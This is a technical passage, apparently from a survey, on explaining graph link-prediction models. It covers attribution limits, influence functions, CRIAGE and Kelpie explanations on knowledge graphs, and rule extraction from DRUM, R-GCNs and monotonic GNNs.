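They also used two real graphs: citations among 159,734 papers on artificial intelligence, and a map of blood vessels in a mouse brain with about 1.7 million nodes. On each, they trained a graph convolutional network (GCN), which scales by degree, and a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Across the four cases, their two statistical tests found only one significant difference between the fast and exact curves. They note that this doesn't prove the curves are the same. Nodes in these graphs have fewer than three neighbours on average, so changed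 nodes are rarely next to each other. The distortion could be much larger in a graph as dense as the drug benchmark ogbl-ddi.

On the citation graph, both the GCN and the GAT gave papers a higher chance of a citation if more of their authors worked for large technology companies. On the brain graph, the GCN's link probability rose with a node's vertical position (the z-coordinate), while the GAT's fell. The two networks were almost equally accurate, with an 88.4% and an 89.4% chance of scoring a true edge above a non-edge.

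Kaczyńska and colleagues suggest that the networks learned opposite relationships, and stress that the curves show what a model has learned, which may differ from the real phenomenon. Both curves could accurately show what their networks learned, even though at most one network can be right about how z affects vessels.

It's also possible that neither curve shows the main way the networks use z. Vessels connect points that are close together, so a useful model would probably compare the two points' positions. Raising one point's z brings it closer to the points above it and further from those below. Averaging over many partners largely cancels these effects, and the small slope that remains could easily differ between models. An analyst could check this by drawing separate curves for partners above and below the point.

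### When attributions can't predict the effect of a change

A feature such as age can have a positive attribution whether the score would rise or fall if the user were slightly older. Suppose that a model uses only age, the baseline is 20, the user is 40, and the score is 1 higher at 40 than at 20. Completeness then makes the attribution 1. One model's score might rise steadily with age, while another's might rise by 2 up to age 30 and then fall by 1. Both models give age the same attribution, but a slightly older user would get a higher score from the first and a lower score from the second.

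Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. Suppose an analyst wants to tell whether a model is rising or falling in a feature near a particular input, and knows only the attribution. Then

(chance of recognising a rising model) + (chance of recognising a falling model) ≤ 1,

where each chance is for the least favourable model of that kind. Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1. The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours, such as whether the model responds to the feature at all.

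The theorem has several conditions:

- The attribution method must be complete. It must also be linear, which means that if the model adds up separate functions of the features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, meet both conditions.
- The feature must vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, and the baseline must include values outside the range that the analyst is asking about.
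- The possible models must include enough piecewise-linear functions, as neural networks of reasonable size do. For linear models, the attributions do reveal the behaviour.

The theorem therefore covers a user's age but not an edge or a word, which is either present or absent. Edges still have a milder form of the problem. A model that added 0.9 for u–q, 0.3 for u–p, 0.8 for v–q and 0.4 for v–r would have the same Shapley values as the tiny predictor, but deleting u–q would lower the additive model's score by 0.9 and the tiny predictor's by 1.8.

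A worst-case result might not matter for models trained in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight tabular or image datasets. They used the attributions to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but not on images. None of the datasets were graphs, so how badly link predictors are affected remains to be tested.

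Their remedy is to change the feature and run the model again, many times if necessary. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect over 90% of the models that respond to a small change, with no false alarms. For a single edge, one deletion is enough. Kaczyńska and colleagues use accumulated local effects to apply the same approach to one feature at a time.

Defenders of attribution can reply that it was meant to divide a score, not to predict the effect of a change, so it should be judged by whether the division follows from reasonable principles. Other researchers have found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is the only method with certain properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, responded with four sets of axioms, each of which only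 integrated gradients satisfies within a class of methods. These results give an analyst a reason to prefer integrated gradients, but they don't show that deleting u–q would change the score by 0.9.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes crediting groups of features instead. It proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed. In the tiny predictor, the natural groups are pairs of edges, with credits of 1.0 for u–q with v–q, 0.8 for u–q with v–r, and 0.6 for u–p with v–q. These credits add up to the score and predict the effect of every deletion. However, they are just the terms of the expanded formula, which is too long to read when the nodes have many neighbours.

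Developers can also build models whose predictions are easier to divide among their inputs. *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes a model for hypergraphs, whose edges can join more than two nodes. Its output for a possible edge is an exact sum of contributions from other edges, so an analyst can remove one contribution without changing the rest. A link predictor that summed a separate effect for each ordinary edge would be just as easy to explain, but it couldn't count common neighbours, because each shared neighbour requires two edges.

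## What can be explained when the only inputs are two names?

A predictor that looks up stored embeddings reads no edges or features when it scores a pair, so an attribution method can only divide the score between the two names. Suppose the stored vectors of u and v have a dot product of 2.4, and a vector of zeros stands for a missing name. Removing either name lowers the score to 0, so Shapley values give each name 1.2. Every other pair also gets an equal split, whatever the model has learned. We could credit the entries of the two vectors instead, but Rossi, Firmani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* that this tells a person little, because the entries are not human-readable.

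The observed edges had their effect earlier, during training.

### How training moves edges into embeddings

Take a dot-product model with the usual loss on edges and sampled non-edges, called the logistic loss, and let p(u, v) again be the predicted probability of an edge. For an observed edge between u and v, one step of gradient descent with step size η changes u's embedding to

z(u) + η · (1 − p(u, v)) · z(v).

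For a sampled non-edge between u and n, the step changes u's embedding to

z(u) − η · p(u, n) · z(n).

An edge therefore adds a little of v's embedding to u's, and a non-edge subtracts a little of n's from it. The other node in each pair changes in the same way. For example, if z(u) = (1, 0) and z(v) = (0.6, 0.8), the score is 0.6 and the probability is 0.65. After one step of size 0.1 on both vectors, they are about (1.02, 0.03) and (0.64, 0.80), and the score is 0.67.

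A trained embedding is its random starting vector plus thousands of these steps. There is a shorter formula if the loss also includes a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of each embedding. With a fixed sample of non-edges, training settles when all the forces on z(u) cancel, so that

λ · z(u) = Σ (1 − p(u, v)) · z(v) − Σ p(u, n) · z(n),

where the first sum covers u's neighbours and the second its sampled non-neighbours. The embedding is then a weighted mixture of the neighbours' embeddings minus a weighted mixture of the non-neighbours'. The neighbours that the model predicts most confidently get the least weight: 0.01 at a probability of 0.99, compared with 0.4 at 0.6.

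This resembles a round of message passing. Chen, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *ReFactor GNNs*, prove an exact version for DistMult, trained with a loss that compares the right object with all other entities. A training fact (s, r, o) changes the subject's vector by a small multiple of

r ⊙ e(o) − Σ P(u) · r ⊙ e(u), summed over all entities u,

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and P(u) is the model's current probability that u is the object. One gradient step on the whole graph is therefore a round of message passing in which each entity adds up messages from its neighbours, plus a correction that involves every entity. After t steps, information can have travelled t edges.

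Chen and colleagues also built a graph neural network from these update rules. On FB15k-237, its score, again based on the rank of the right answer, was 0.33, compared with 0.30 for ordinary DistMult and 0.25 for an earlier graph neural network. In a six-layer version that used text descriptions of the entities, removing the correction for non-neighbours lowered the score from 0.486 to 0.452, so the pushes away from other entities also carry information.

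We could in principle expand a stored embedding into walks through the training graph, as we did for the tiny predictor. But two rounds of message passing gave 160,000 terms there, and training has thousands of rounds, with weights that change at every step. The starting vectors matter too. Méroué and colleagues got noticeably different predictions by changing only those vectors, although Chen and colleagues say the vectors play no major role after convergence.

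Researchers therefore ask a narrower question: which training facts would have changed the prediction if they had been missing?

### A town in Wales

Rossi and colleagues give an example from YAGO3-10, a benchmark knowledge graph. A model correctly predicts the missing fact (Penarth, located in, Wales). Three of the training facts place Penarth, a Welsh town, in South Wales, in Glamorgan and in the Vale of Glamorgan.

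A toy version shows how such facts combine. Suppose that these are Penarth's only facts, that all three places have the same vector as Wales, with length 1, and that every relation weight is 1. Set λ to 0.1, ignore non-facts, and keep every vector fixed except Penarth's. Penarth's vector then points in the same direction as Wales's. If its length is x, Wales scores x, and with k facts the formula above becomes

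0.1x = k · (1 − σ(x)).

| Facts kept | Score for Wales | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.43 | |
| 2 | 2.13 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.63 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.43 |

The mixture formula assigns each of the three facts a contribution of 0.81, and the three contributions add up to the full score. Deleting one fact and retraining lowers the score by only 0.30, because the weights of the other two rise from 0.081 to 0.106. In the tiny predictor, the drops from deleting single edges added up to twice the score, since the edges worked in pairs. Here the drops add up to 0.90, well below the score, because the facts can replace one another. Wales loses its lead over other places only when all three facts are deleted.

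### Influence functions and CRIAGE

Retraining a large model once for every candidate fact takes too long. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to machine learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining:

1. At the end of training, the gradient of the total loss is zero.
2. Deleting a fact takes its share out of the total, so the gradient is no longer zero.
3. Near the trained parameters, the loss is roughly quadratic. Its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian H, shows how far the parameters must move to reach the new minimum.
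4. The gradient of the target's score converts this movement into a change in the score.

The result is

change in score ≈ −(1 − p) · gᵀ H⁻¹ f,

where p is the model's probability for the deleted fact, f is the gradient of that fact's score and g the gradient of the target's. In the toy example, f and g are both 1 and H is 0.1 + 3 × 0.081 × 0.919 = 0.32, so the estimate for one fact is −0.25. The true change is −0.30. But adding up the estimates for all three facts gives −0.75, while deleting them all changes the score by −2.43. The approximation works for a small change to the data and can fail badly for a group of redundant facts.

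The Hessian is also enormous, with more than eight trillion entries if each of the 14,541 entities in FB15k-237 has 200 numbers. Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019), in *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*, avoid this with a method named CRIAGE. They consider only facts that have the same object as the target, and assume that deleting one changes only the object's embedding, which reduces the Hessian to 200 × 200 = 40,000 entries.

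CRIAGE's estimates were tested on two small graphs, Nations with 14 entities and Kinship with 104. For ten random targets on each, the neighbouring facts were deleted one at a time, the model was retrained after each deletion, and the facts were ranked by their true effect. CRIAGE's ranking correlated with the true ranking at 0.94 on Nations and 0.99 on Kinship. Full influence functions reached 0.99 on both, but ran out of memory with more than ten dimensions. Ranking the facts by the model's confidence in them gave a correlation of about zero, so the facts a model scores highest aren't necessarily the ones its other predictions depend on.

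CRIAGE also helped find errors. Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted a false fact next to each of 100 true ones, retrained DistMult, and picked the neighbouring fact with the least influence as the suspect. The suspect was the false fact 55% of the time when only the false fact's subject was random, and 42% of the time when its relation was random too. Guessing was right 19.7% of the time.

For graphs without named relations, *Adversarial Robustness of Probabilistic Network Embedding for Link Prediction* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2021) similarly measures how an embedding model's predictions change when one edge is added or deleted.

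### Kelpie

Rossi and colleagues designed Kelpie to find groups of facts that explain a prediction. A necessary explanation is the smallest set of the subject's training facts whose removal would change the model's answer. A sufficient explanation is the smallest set that would make the model give the same answer for other entities if they had those facts. For the prediction that Barack Obama's nationality is American, the fact that he was president of the USA might be sufficient, because adding "president of the USA" to Xi Jinping's facts could make the model predict that Xi is American. It might not be necessary, since Obama's membership of the US Congress could support the same answer.

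To find a necessary explanation, Kelpie takes these steps:

1. It lists the training facts that mention the subject and keeps the 20 whose other entity is closest in the graph to the predicted answer.
2. It freezes the trained model, adds a copy of the subject with a random starting vector, and trains only that vector on the subject's facts.
3. It trains another copy in the same way but leaves out the candidate facts.
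4. It compares the rank of the predicted answer for the two copies. Using a retrained copy in place of the original subject cancels some of the noise that retraining adds.
5. It tries single facts and then sets of up to four, starting with those whose members had the largest effects individually. It stops when a set lowers the answer's rank by enough, typically five places. If none does, it returns the best set it has found.

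To find a sufficient explanation, Kelpie trains copies of ten other entities with and without the added facts. It accepts a set of facts if adding them moves the answer, on average, at least 90% of the way to first place in the ranking.

The toy calculation for Penarth is this kind of partial retraining, since only Penarth's vector could change. The real model behaved similarly. CRIAGE and another method that picks single facts both chose the fact about South Wales, and deleting it didn't change the prediction. Kelpie chose all three facts, and the model retrained without them no longer predicted "Wales".

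### Tests by deletion and retraining

Rossi and colleagues repeated this check on a larger scale. They took 100 correct predictions, deleted the facts in their necessary explanations from the training data, retrained the model from scratch, and counted how many correct answers lost first place. For sufficient explanations, they added the facts to 1,000 combinations of an entity and a prediction, and counted how many answers moved into first place.

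The table gives the necessary result and then the sufficient result, both in percentage points, for ComplEx, a relative of DistMult that can represent directional relations. WN18RR contains relations between English words. Data poisoning, the other single-fact method, shifts the subject's vector slightly in the direction that lowers the prediction's score and picks the fact whose own score falls most.

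| Method | FB15k-237 | WN18RR | YAGO3-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIAGE | 9.0 / 3.5 | 18.0 / 11.0 | 5.0 / 0.0 |
| Data poisoning | 34.0 / 24.5 | 75.0 / 83.6 | 81.0 / 83.5 |
| Kelpie, one fact only | 44.0 / 32.0 | 70.0 / 83.4 | 87.0 / 84.7 |
| Kelpie, up to four facts | 59.0 / 37.7 | 98.0 / 83.4 | 96.0 / 85.8 |

Allowing an explanation to include several facts made a large difference to necessary explanations and little to sufficient ones. Redundancy among the facts would produce this pattern, because one fact can be enough for an answer even when no single fact is essential.

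CRIAGE can have near-perfect correlations and still do poorly here because the earlier test measured how well it ranked its candidate facts, while this one measures whether its top choice can overturn a prediction. For Penarth, the candidates would mostly be other facts about Wales, and a country has so many of these that losing one would hardly affect the prediction.

Deleting all 100 explanations together weakens the test, because a prediction could fail due to facts deleted for another prediction. It could also fail because of chance variation in retraining. CRIAGE's results suggest that both effects are modest for ComplEx, since deleting its 100 facts displaced at most 18% of the answers. But Kelpie deletes up to four times as many facts, so its deletions could have larger side effects.

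Kondylakis independently found similar numbers in *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2022 Paper*. However, in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025) found a much weaker effect with the same kind of model on FB15k-237. After they deleted Kelpie's facts for 50 top-ranked predictions, 72% of the answers still ranked first, a drop of 28 points instead of 59. With samples of 50 and 100 predictions, chance alone is unlikely to explain this gap. The studies may have trained or retrained their models differently.

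Of the methods that Lonardi and colleagues compared, Kelpie had the largest effect, lowering the right answer by an average of 0.58 places, but it used 3.92 facts per explanation, close to its limit of four. Data poisoning used one fact and lowered the right answer by an average of 0.30 places. Lonardi and colleagues argue that a larger effect alone doesn't make a longer explanation better, and that studies should report length and effect together. Many of the 50 answers kept their rank whichever method chose the facts.

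Some predictions may not depend on the subject's facts at all. Rossi and colleagues suggest this is why every method did worse on FB15k-237, where biases in the data make some answers easy to predict regardless of the training facts about the subject. For example, if most people in a dataset are American, a model could give the right nationality for someone it has almost no information about. No set of that person's facts is then necessary for the prediction, so Kelpie, which searches only those facts, can't find the real cause.

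### What "sufficient" leaves out

Sufficient explanations have a different gap, in that they can leave out facts the prediction depends on. Lonardi and colleagues describe a small graph in which Paris is in Île-de-France, Île-de-France is in France, and France is in Europe. Together, these facts support the prediction that Paris is in Europe. Kelpie's definition allows only the first, because the other two don't mention Paris and so can't transfer to another city. The explanation "Paris is in Île-de-France" works only if the other two facts stay in the training data.

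A stricter definition would require the model to make the same prediction after training on the explanation alone. But an embedding model can't learn useful vectors from one or three facts. Some researchers approximate this test with a graph neural network trained to imitate the embedding model, and they keep the embeddings of distant entities frozen. As Lonardi and colleagues note, those frozen embeddings already contain information from the rest of the graph, so the explanation still isn't sufficient by itself.

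### Explaining one model by training another

The drop of 0.30 in the toy example is for a model trained without one of the facts. Editing the database doesn't change the stored model's score. The drop can help a data curator decide which facts to check before the next training run, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know how the current model computes its score. *From Latent to Lucid* (2024), which introduces another explainer, equates faithfulness with necessary explanations, but strictly, such explanations are faithful to the training procedure.

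Kelpie's estimates use another model, in which only the subject's vector has changed. If the model were fully retrained without Penarth's fact about Glamorgan, the vectors of Glamorgan and its other neighbours would change too. Partial retraining ignores these indirect effects, so the researchers check its results by training from scratch.

Even that check is noisy because predictions vary between training runs. An analyst should therefore retrain several times with the facts and several times without them. With 20 candidate facts, there are 6,195 possible sets of one to four facts, so testing them all with five runs each would take about 31,000 trainings. Kelpie usually needs a few dozen or a few hundred partial retrainings, and finds an explanation in seconds or minutes. When Rossi and colleagues replaced its search with a standard method for estimating Shapley values, it needed hundreds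 of thousands of partial retrainings.

Other methods avoid retraining. *Explainable Representations for Relation Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* (2023) describes one for models that build a pair's representation from the concepts its two entities share. It deletes one shared concept from the representation and runs the prediction again. This shows what the same model would predict without that concept, but the method works only if the representation has separable parts.

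*Hakken* (Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues, 2026) predicts undiscovered relations between biomedical concepts from a graph of about 7.1 million facts. It explains each prediction with a surrogate, a graph neural network trained to reproduce the predictor's scores. The system lists paths between the two concepts, then runs the surrogate on the graph with only a path's facts and again with those facts deleted. The score from the first run measures the path's sufficiency, and the drop in score after deletion measures its necessity. Hakken's predictor also takes the graph and research texts as input, but the explainer needs only the predictor's scores, so it could be applied to a model that looks up names.

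The surrogate responds immediately when the graph is edited, unlike a table of stored embeddings. But even if it matches the original model's scores on the full graph, it may not respond to deletions as a retrained model would. Laboratory experiments confirmed two of the system's predictions, which supports the predictor rather than the explanations.

### Do the explanations help people?

Rossi and colleagues showed explanations of 36 correct predictions to 44 people, most of whom had no computing background. The participants rated the explanations 8.6 out of 10 for clarity. They chose the right answer 84.9% of the time when asked what would happen if someone removed or added the listed facts. Their trust averaged 7.1 out of 10 for ComplEx and 5.6 for TransE, the less accurate model.

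These answers show that participants understood what "necessary" and "sufficient" mean. Anyone who knows that an explanation is necessary can work out that removing it should change the prediction, without learning anything new about the model. The study didn't ask them to predict the model's answer to a different question.

Some explanations could help with that. For several footballers, Kelpie's explanations showed that the model predicted their birthplace from the team they played for or were affiliated to. A reader could use this to guess the model's answer for another footballer, and expect a mistake if he plays abroad. Other explanations depend on outside knowledge. Kelpie explained the prediction that Billy Halop acted in *Hell's Kitchen* by listing three of his other films. The researchers recognised him as one of the Dead End Kids, a group of actors who often worked together. The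 data doesn't include the group, and the explanation leaves out the facts about his colleagues because Kelpie selects only from facts that mention Halop.

Researchers could run a stricter test by showing people explanations for some predictions and asking them to predict the model's answers to new queries, with a control group that sees no explanations. They could run this test more cheaply with a language model instead of people, but they would need to disguise the names, because the language model's training data probably includes facts such as Penarth being in Wales.

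## Can the mechanism be restated as logical rules?

Kelpie's explanations for several footballers suggested that the model predicted a player's birthplace from his team, but a reader had to infer this pattern from individual cases. A logical rule states such a pattern directly. For example:

born in(x, z) and located in(z, y) → national of(x, y)

An example of a logical rule is "if X was born in city Y and Y lies in country Z, then X is a national of Z", where the letters stand for any entities. *SLogic* (2025), a method for learning rules, calls the part before "then" the premises and the part after it the conclusion.

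Logical rules would be an ideal way to explain how the model uses its inputs. A single rule covers every person in the graph, including people added after training, and a user can check it against the recorded facts without running the model. But this only helps if the rule matches what the model does.

### Soundness and completeness

A rule is sound for a model if, on any graph, the model predicts everything that the rule derives. A set of rules is complete if, on any graph, it derives everything that the model predicts. *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of rules faithful if it is complete and every rule in it is sound.

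Their example is a model that suggests diagnoses. Alice has a fever, which can indicate flu or tuberculosis, and has met someone with flu. The model predicts only flu. The rule "anyone with a symptom of a disease has that disease" is unsound for this model, because the rule also derives tuberculosis. An incomplete set of rules may leave the flu prediction unexplained.

The nationality rule is wrong about some people born abroad, yet it could be sound for a model that makes the same mistakes.

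The definitions also require a threshold that turns scores into yes-or-no predictions, and a model that can run on any graph. A table of stored embeddings doesn't meet the second requirement, so the methods below apply to models that use the edges when they score a pair.

### Neural LP and DRUM

Some link predictors have a structure that resembles a list of rules. *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (2017) introduced one named Neural LP, and *DRUM* (2019) introduced a successor. Both follow paths through the graph and learn how much weight to give each relation at each step. For paths of two steps, the score in its simplest form is

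score(s, t) = Σ a₁(P) · a₂(Q) · (number of paths from s to t that follow P and then Q),

summed over all pairs of relations P and Q. The weights a₁ and a₂ depend on the relation that the model is predicting. Each pair of relations gives the premises of a possible rule, and the product a₁(P) · a₂(Q) is its confidence. To extract rules, an analyst lists those with the highest confidence.

If a model has only one set of weights, giving weight to correct rules can also give weight to incorrect ones. Suppose it needs the rules "the brother of a parent is an uncle" and "the husband of an aunt is an uncle". It gives "brother" and "husband" a weight of 0.5 each at the first step, and "parent" and "aunt" 0.5 each at the second. Both rules then have a confidence of 0.25, but so does "the husband of a parent is an uncle", which usually describes a father.

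Neural LP has this problem, and two of its top three rules were wrong for each of "wife" and "son". DRUM adds up several sub-models with separate weights, so each sub-model can hold one of the rules. When people read down each model's list of rules and marked the first mistake, DRUM's list had more correct rules before that point. This test shows that DRUM's rules describe families more accurately, but not that they match DRUM's predictions.

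### A model that needs two paths

Wang and colleagues show why the extracted rules can fail to match the model. Their small DRUM model follows "has met" in the first step and "has the disease" in the second. Each step has a weight of 1, and the threshold is 1.5. The extracted rule is "anyone who has met a person with a disease has that disease", with a confidence of 1.

| Flu patients Alice has met | Model's score | Model predicts flu | Rule derives flu |
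|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| 2 | 2 | yes | yes |

The model counts paths, whereas a rule applies whenever at least one path exists. If the analyst keeps the rule, it is unsound for a patient with one contact. If the analyst keeps only rules whose confidence exceeds the model's threshold, this rule is dropped and no remaining rule explains the predictions for patients with two contacts. The same problem would arise with a common-neighbour predictor that requires at least two shared friends to predict a friendship.

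For this model, the exact rule must require two different contacts with flu. Wang and colleagues prove that using the model's threshold as the cut-off always gives sound rules, but that for some DRUM models no set of ordinary rules is faithful. On 12 benchmark graphs, the sound rules derived less than 7% of DRUM's predictions, and sometimes none. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik had reached similar conclusions about Neural LP in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (2022).

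Rules that can require several different paths can describe any DRUM model exactly, but finding them is rarely practical. With ten relations, each usable in both directions, there are 400 kinds of two-step path. If each kind might have to occur zero, one or two times, the extraction method has to consider 3⁴⁰⁰ combinations for every relation the model predicts.

Wang and colleagues offer two methods that need less computation. One works on a single fixed graph and produces a sound rule for each prediction, listing the kinds of path between the two entities and how many of each are needed. It took less than three minutes on every benchmark, but the rules can have many premises and may not cover predictions on another graph.

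The other option changes the model so that only the strongest path counts. Every rule with a confidence above the threshold is then sound, and together these rules are complete. But the model can no longer combine evidence, as in "a person who was born in a country and lives there is a citizen". Its F1 score was within two points of DRUM's on 7 of the 13 benchmarks. It was 6 to 14 points lower on four graphs of English words, and it fell from 85.4 to 31.9 on one graph of general facts. On a graph of family relations, it rose from 89.4 to 93.1.

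One of the top rules from the family graph was "the brother of an uncle is an uncle". This describes exactly what the model does, but it isn't always true, because the uncle's brother may be the child's father.

Extracting rules from later rule learners has been similarly difficult. *GLIDR* (2025) tried several extraction methods and found that none worked best for every rule. One extracted rule for "niece" seemed to be a compromise between the niece of an uncle and the niece of an aunt.

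### Accurate networks without sound rules

A relational graph convolutional network (R-GCN) passes messages with separate weights for each relation. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) tested R-GCNs on graphs to which they had added the consequences of known rules. On one of these graphs, most of the facts to be predicted followed from rules as simple as "if x has relation R to y, then x also has relation S to y". The R-GCN was 99.66% accurate, but none of those rules was sound for it. They prove that no other rule was sound for it either, and the same was true of every R-GCN they trained in the normal way.

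Negative weights can make a rule fail as facts are added to the graph. Suppose a network gives the conclusion a score of 2 when the premise is true, subtracts 0.01 for each neighbour of a certain kind, and has a threshold of 1. The rule holds for an entity with 50 such neighbours, but with 101 the score is 0.99 and the network no longer predicts the conclusion. The proof works by adding enough facts to the graph to push each output below its threshold.

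This test is strict because a single counterexample makes a rule unsound, even if no real graph would contain so many neighbours of that kind. The result therefore doesn't show that the networks ignored the planted rules, and their accuracy suggests they mostly followed the rules on graphs like the training data. Morris and colleagues leave looser definitions of soundness to future work.

### Networks without negative weights

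They also trained networks in which they set every negative weight to zero after each training step. New facts can then never lower a score, a property called monotonicity. It makes rules easy to check. The analyst builds the smallest graph in which the premises are true and runs the network on it. If the network predicts the conclusion there, it will do so on every larger graph that contains the premises. (The analyst also has to try the cases where two letters stand for the same entity.)

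*On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (2023) proves that a whole network of this kind is equivalent to a set of rules. The network must combine the values of a node's neighbours by adding them or taking the largest, and the rules may need a condition that two entities differ, as in the flu example.

The table compares normal R-GCNs with monotonic ones and gives the number of sound rules found for the monotonic networks. All figures are averages over ten runs.

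| Graph | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, monotonic | Rules with one premise | Rules with two premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English words, simple planted rules | 99.66% | 99.67% | 24 | 2,348 |
| English words, planted rules with exceptions | 89.0% | 66.87% | 31 | 3,042 |
| WN18RRv1 (English words) | 94.0% | 95.18% | 7 | 681 |
| NELLv1 (general facts) | 60.4% | 91.94% | 26 | 3,300 |
| FB237v1 (general facts) | 68.4% | 74.95% | 13,640 | not checked |

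The restriction hurts performance most on the graph with exceptions. Some of its rules have the form "R implies T unless y has an S link". A monotonic network can't learn these rules, because adding the S link would have to remove a prediction.

The large gain on NELLv1 may be due more to the threshold than to the network. Morris and colleagues had few suitable examples for choosing thresholds on the benchmarks. By a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, the normal network did slightly better on the NELLv1 and WN18RRv1 validation data.

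The rule counts are also less impressive than they look, because adding an unnecessary premise to a sound rule in a monotonic network always gives another sound rule. The three graphs of English words in the table each have about 98 two-premise rules for every one-premise rule, so most of the two-premise rules are probably one-premise rules with an unnecessary premise added.

### Rules that monotonic networks can't isolate

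Because of how these networks encode the graph, they can predict a link only between two entities that already appear together in some fact. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) removes this limit by adding a decoder such as DistMult, again without negative weights. The paper excludes TransE and RotatE because both subtract one embedding from another. Exact sets of rules still exist for several combinations of encoder and decoder. Accuracy either fell slightly or rose.

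But the encoder embeds each entity separately, which causes the same difficulty as in the ring of six nodes. In a network that takes the largest of its neighbours' values, the nationality rule can be sound only if some broader rule is sound too. One such rule is

born in(x, z₁) and located in(z₂, y) → national of(x, y),

which no longer requires the two cities to be the same. It makes anyone born in a city a national of every country that contains one. The network can't have the rule that a person would write down without also having one that is clearly too broad.

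Networks that average the values of a node's neighbours are even more limited. In *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, Morris and Horrocks (2025) describe one that predicts a property when at least half of a node's neighbours have it, which no formula of first-order logic can express. A rule such as "a node with three neighbours of type A is of type B" fails because adding a thousand neighbours of other types brings the average close to zero. Morris and Horrocks prove that, in link prediction, the only sound rules of a broad class are those whose premises concern x and y alone, and more specific versions of those rules. This excludes a rule that infers nationality through a city, unless the network predicts nationality for every pair it considers.

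On a graph with planted symmetry rules, these averaging networks were 100% accurate but had a mean of only 0.4 sound rules each. Monotonic networks that add up neighbours' values were also 100% accurate, and all the planted rules were sound for them. An analyst therefore can't use accuracy to identify which networks have learned the rules.

Some of the sound rules were absurd. For a node classification task on a university dataset, one rule was "everything is a publication". Publications had no incoming edges in the data, so the network had learned to give this answer for nodes that received no messages.

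Morris and Horrocks can also produce a sound rule for any single prediction by describing the node's surroundings in full, including how many neighbours it has. On the university data, these rules had 25 premises on average, or 11 when the method looked for a simpler rule first.

### Influential paths and learned rules

Path-based predictors offer a less formal explanation. NBFNet, a graph neural network for knowledge graphs, starts message passing at one node of the pair and scores the link using the paths from that node to the other. Its explanations list the most influential paths, such as "Marie was born in Lyon, and Lyon is in France". Such a path is easy to check, but it explains only one prediction and doesn't guarantee the same answer for someone else born in Lyon.

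A list of paths also leaves out how the model combines them. For the flu model, it would show Alice's two contacts with equal influence, but not that both are necessary. It also can't show an influence that doesn't form a path, such as a model's bias towards a common nationality.

The explanation also depends on which paths are considered. The Hakken system of Besold and colleagues tests paths with a surrogate model. In its laboratory study, it considered only the shortest paths between two concepts, typically two to four steps long. The system then reorders the most influential paths to favour different kinds of path, so its final list is not ranked purely by influence.

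Rule learners such as AnyBURL and RuleN need no extraction step because their model is already a set of rules. They search the graph for rules and apply them directly to predict missing facts. A learner can estimate a rule's confidence from the data. If the nationality rule applies to 1,000 people and is correct for 900 of them, its confidence is 0.9.

The developer has to decide how to score an answer that several rules support. Using only the most confident rule gives a short explanation but ignores the other evidence. Adding up the confidences uses all the evidence, but the explanation has to include every rule that applied. Rules learned from the data don't explain a neural network trained on the same data, even if their predictions often agree.

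### The price of a clear statement

A developer can remove some of the negative weights and keep the rest. Morris and colleagues tried this in 2024 by setting the smallest weights to zero until more than a chosen share of the network's outputs were monotonic. They then checked how many of the planted rules without exceptions were sound on the graph with exceptions.

| Share of outputs required to be monotonic | Accuracy | Planted rules that were sound |
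|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 89.0% | 0% |
| More than 0% | 79.5% | 0% |
| More than 25% | 71.1% | 8% |
| More than 50% | 69.6% | 30% |
| All | 66.9% | 52% |

The first step lowered accuracy by almost ten points and made none of the planted rules sound. On graphs whose rules have no exceptions, full monotonicity lowered accuracy very little. The accuracy lost in exchange for a clear statement therefore depends mainly on whether the data contain patterns that the restricted model can't express, such as exceptions or combined evidence. A developer usually has to accept the restriction before training, when they may not know which of these patterns the data contain.

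## How far has reverse engineering of small relational models got?

Restricting a network before training can make its rules easy to state. Another approach is to leave the training unchanged, choose a model small enough to study in full, and work out what its parameters do. Researchers call this reverse engineering, or mechanistic interpretability. A full account would cover which function the model computes, how its parameters compute it, and why training produced those parameters. Researchers often establish only one of the three.

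### Relations with a short description

In *GenEFT*, Baek, Liu and Tegmark (2024) trained link predictors on 30 items, which form 900 ordered pairs, counting each item with itself. The model stores an embedding for each item and passes two embeddings to a small neural network, which returns the probability that the pair is related. The researchers choose the relation, such as "equal modulo 3" (the two numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 3) or "greater than".

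For "equal modulo 3", an ideal model needs one number per item. It places the items at three points on a line according to their remainders, say 0, 1 and 2, and scores a pair with

ReLU(0.1 − (z(x) − z(y))²),

which is 0.1 if the two items are at the same point and 0 otherwise. For "greater than", it places the items on a line in order and checks the sign of the difference. In both cases the mechanistic account and the input-level account match. The embedding records the remainder or the rank, and the decoder compares two of them.

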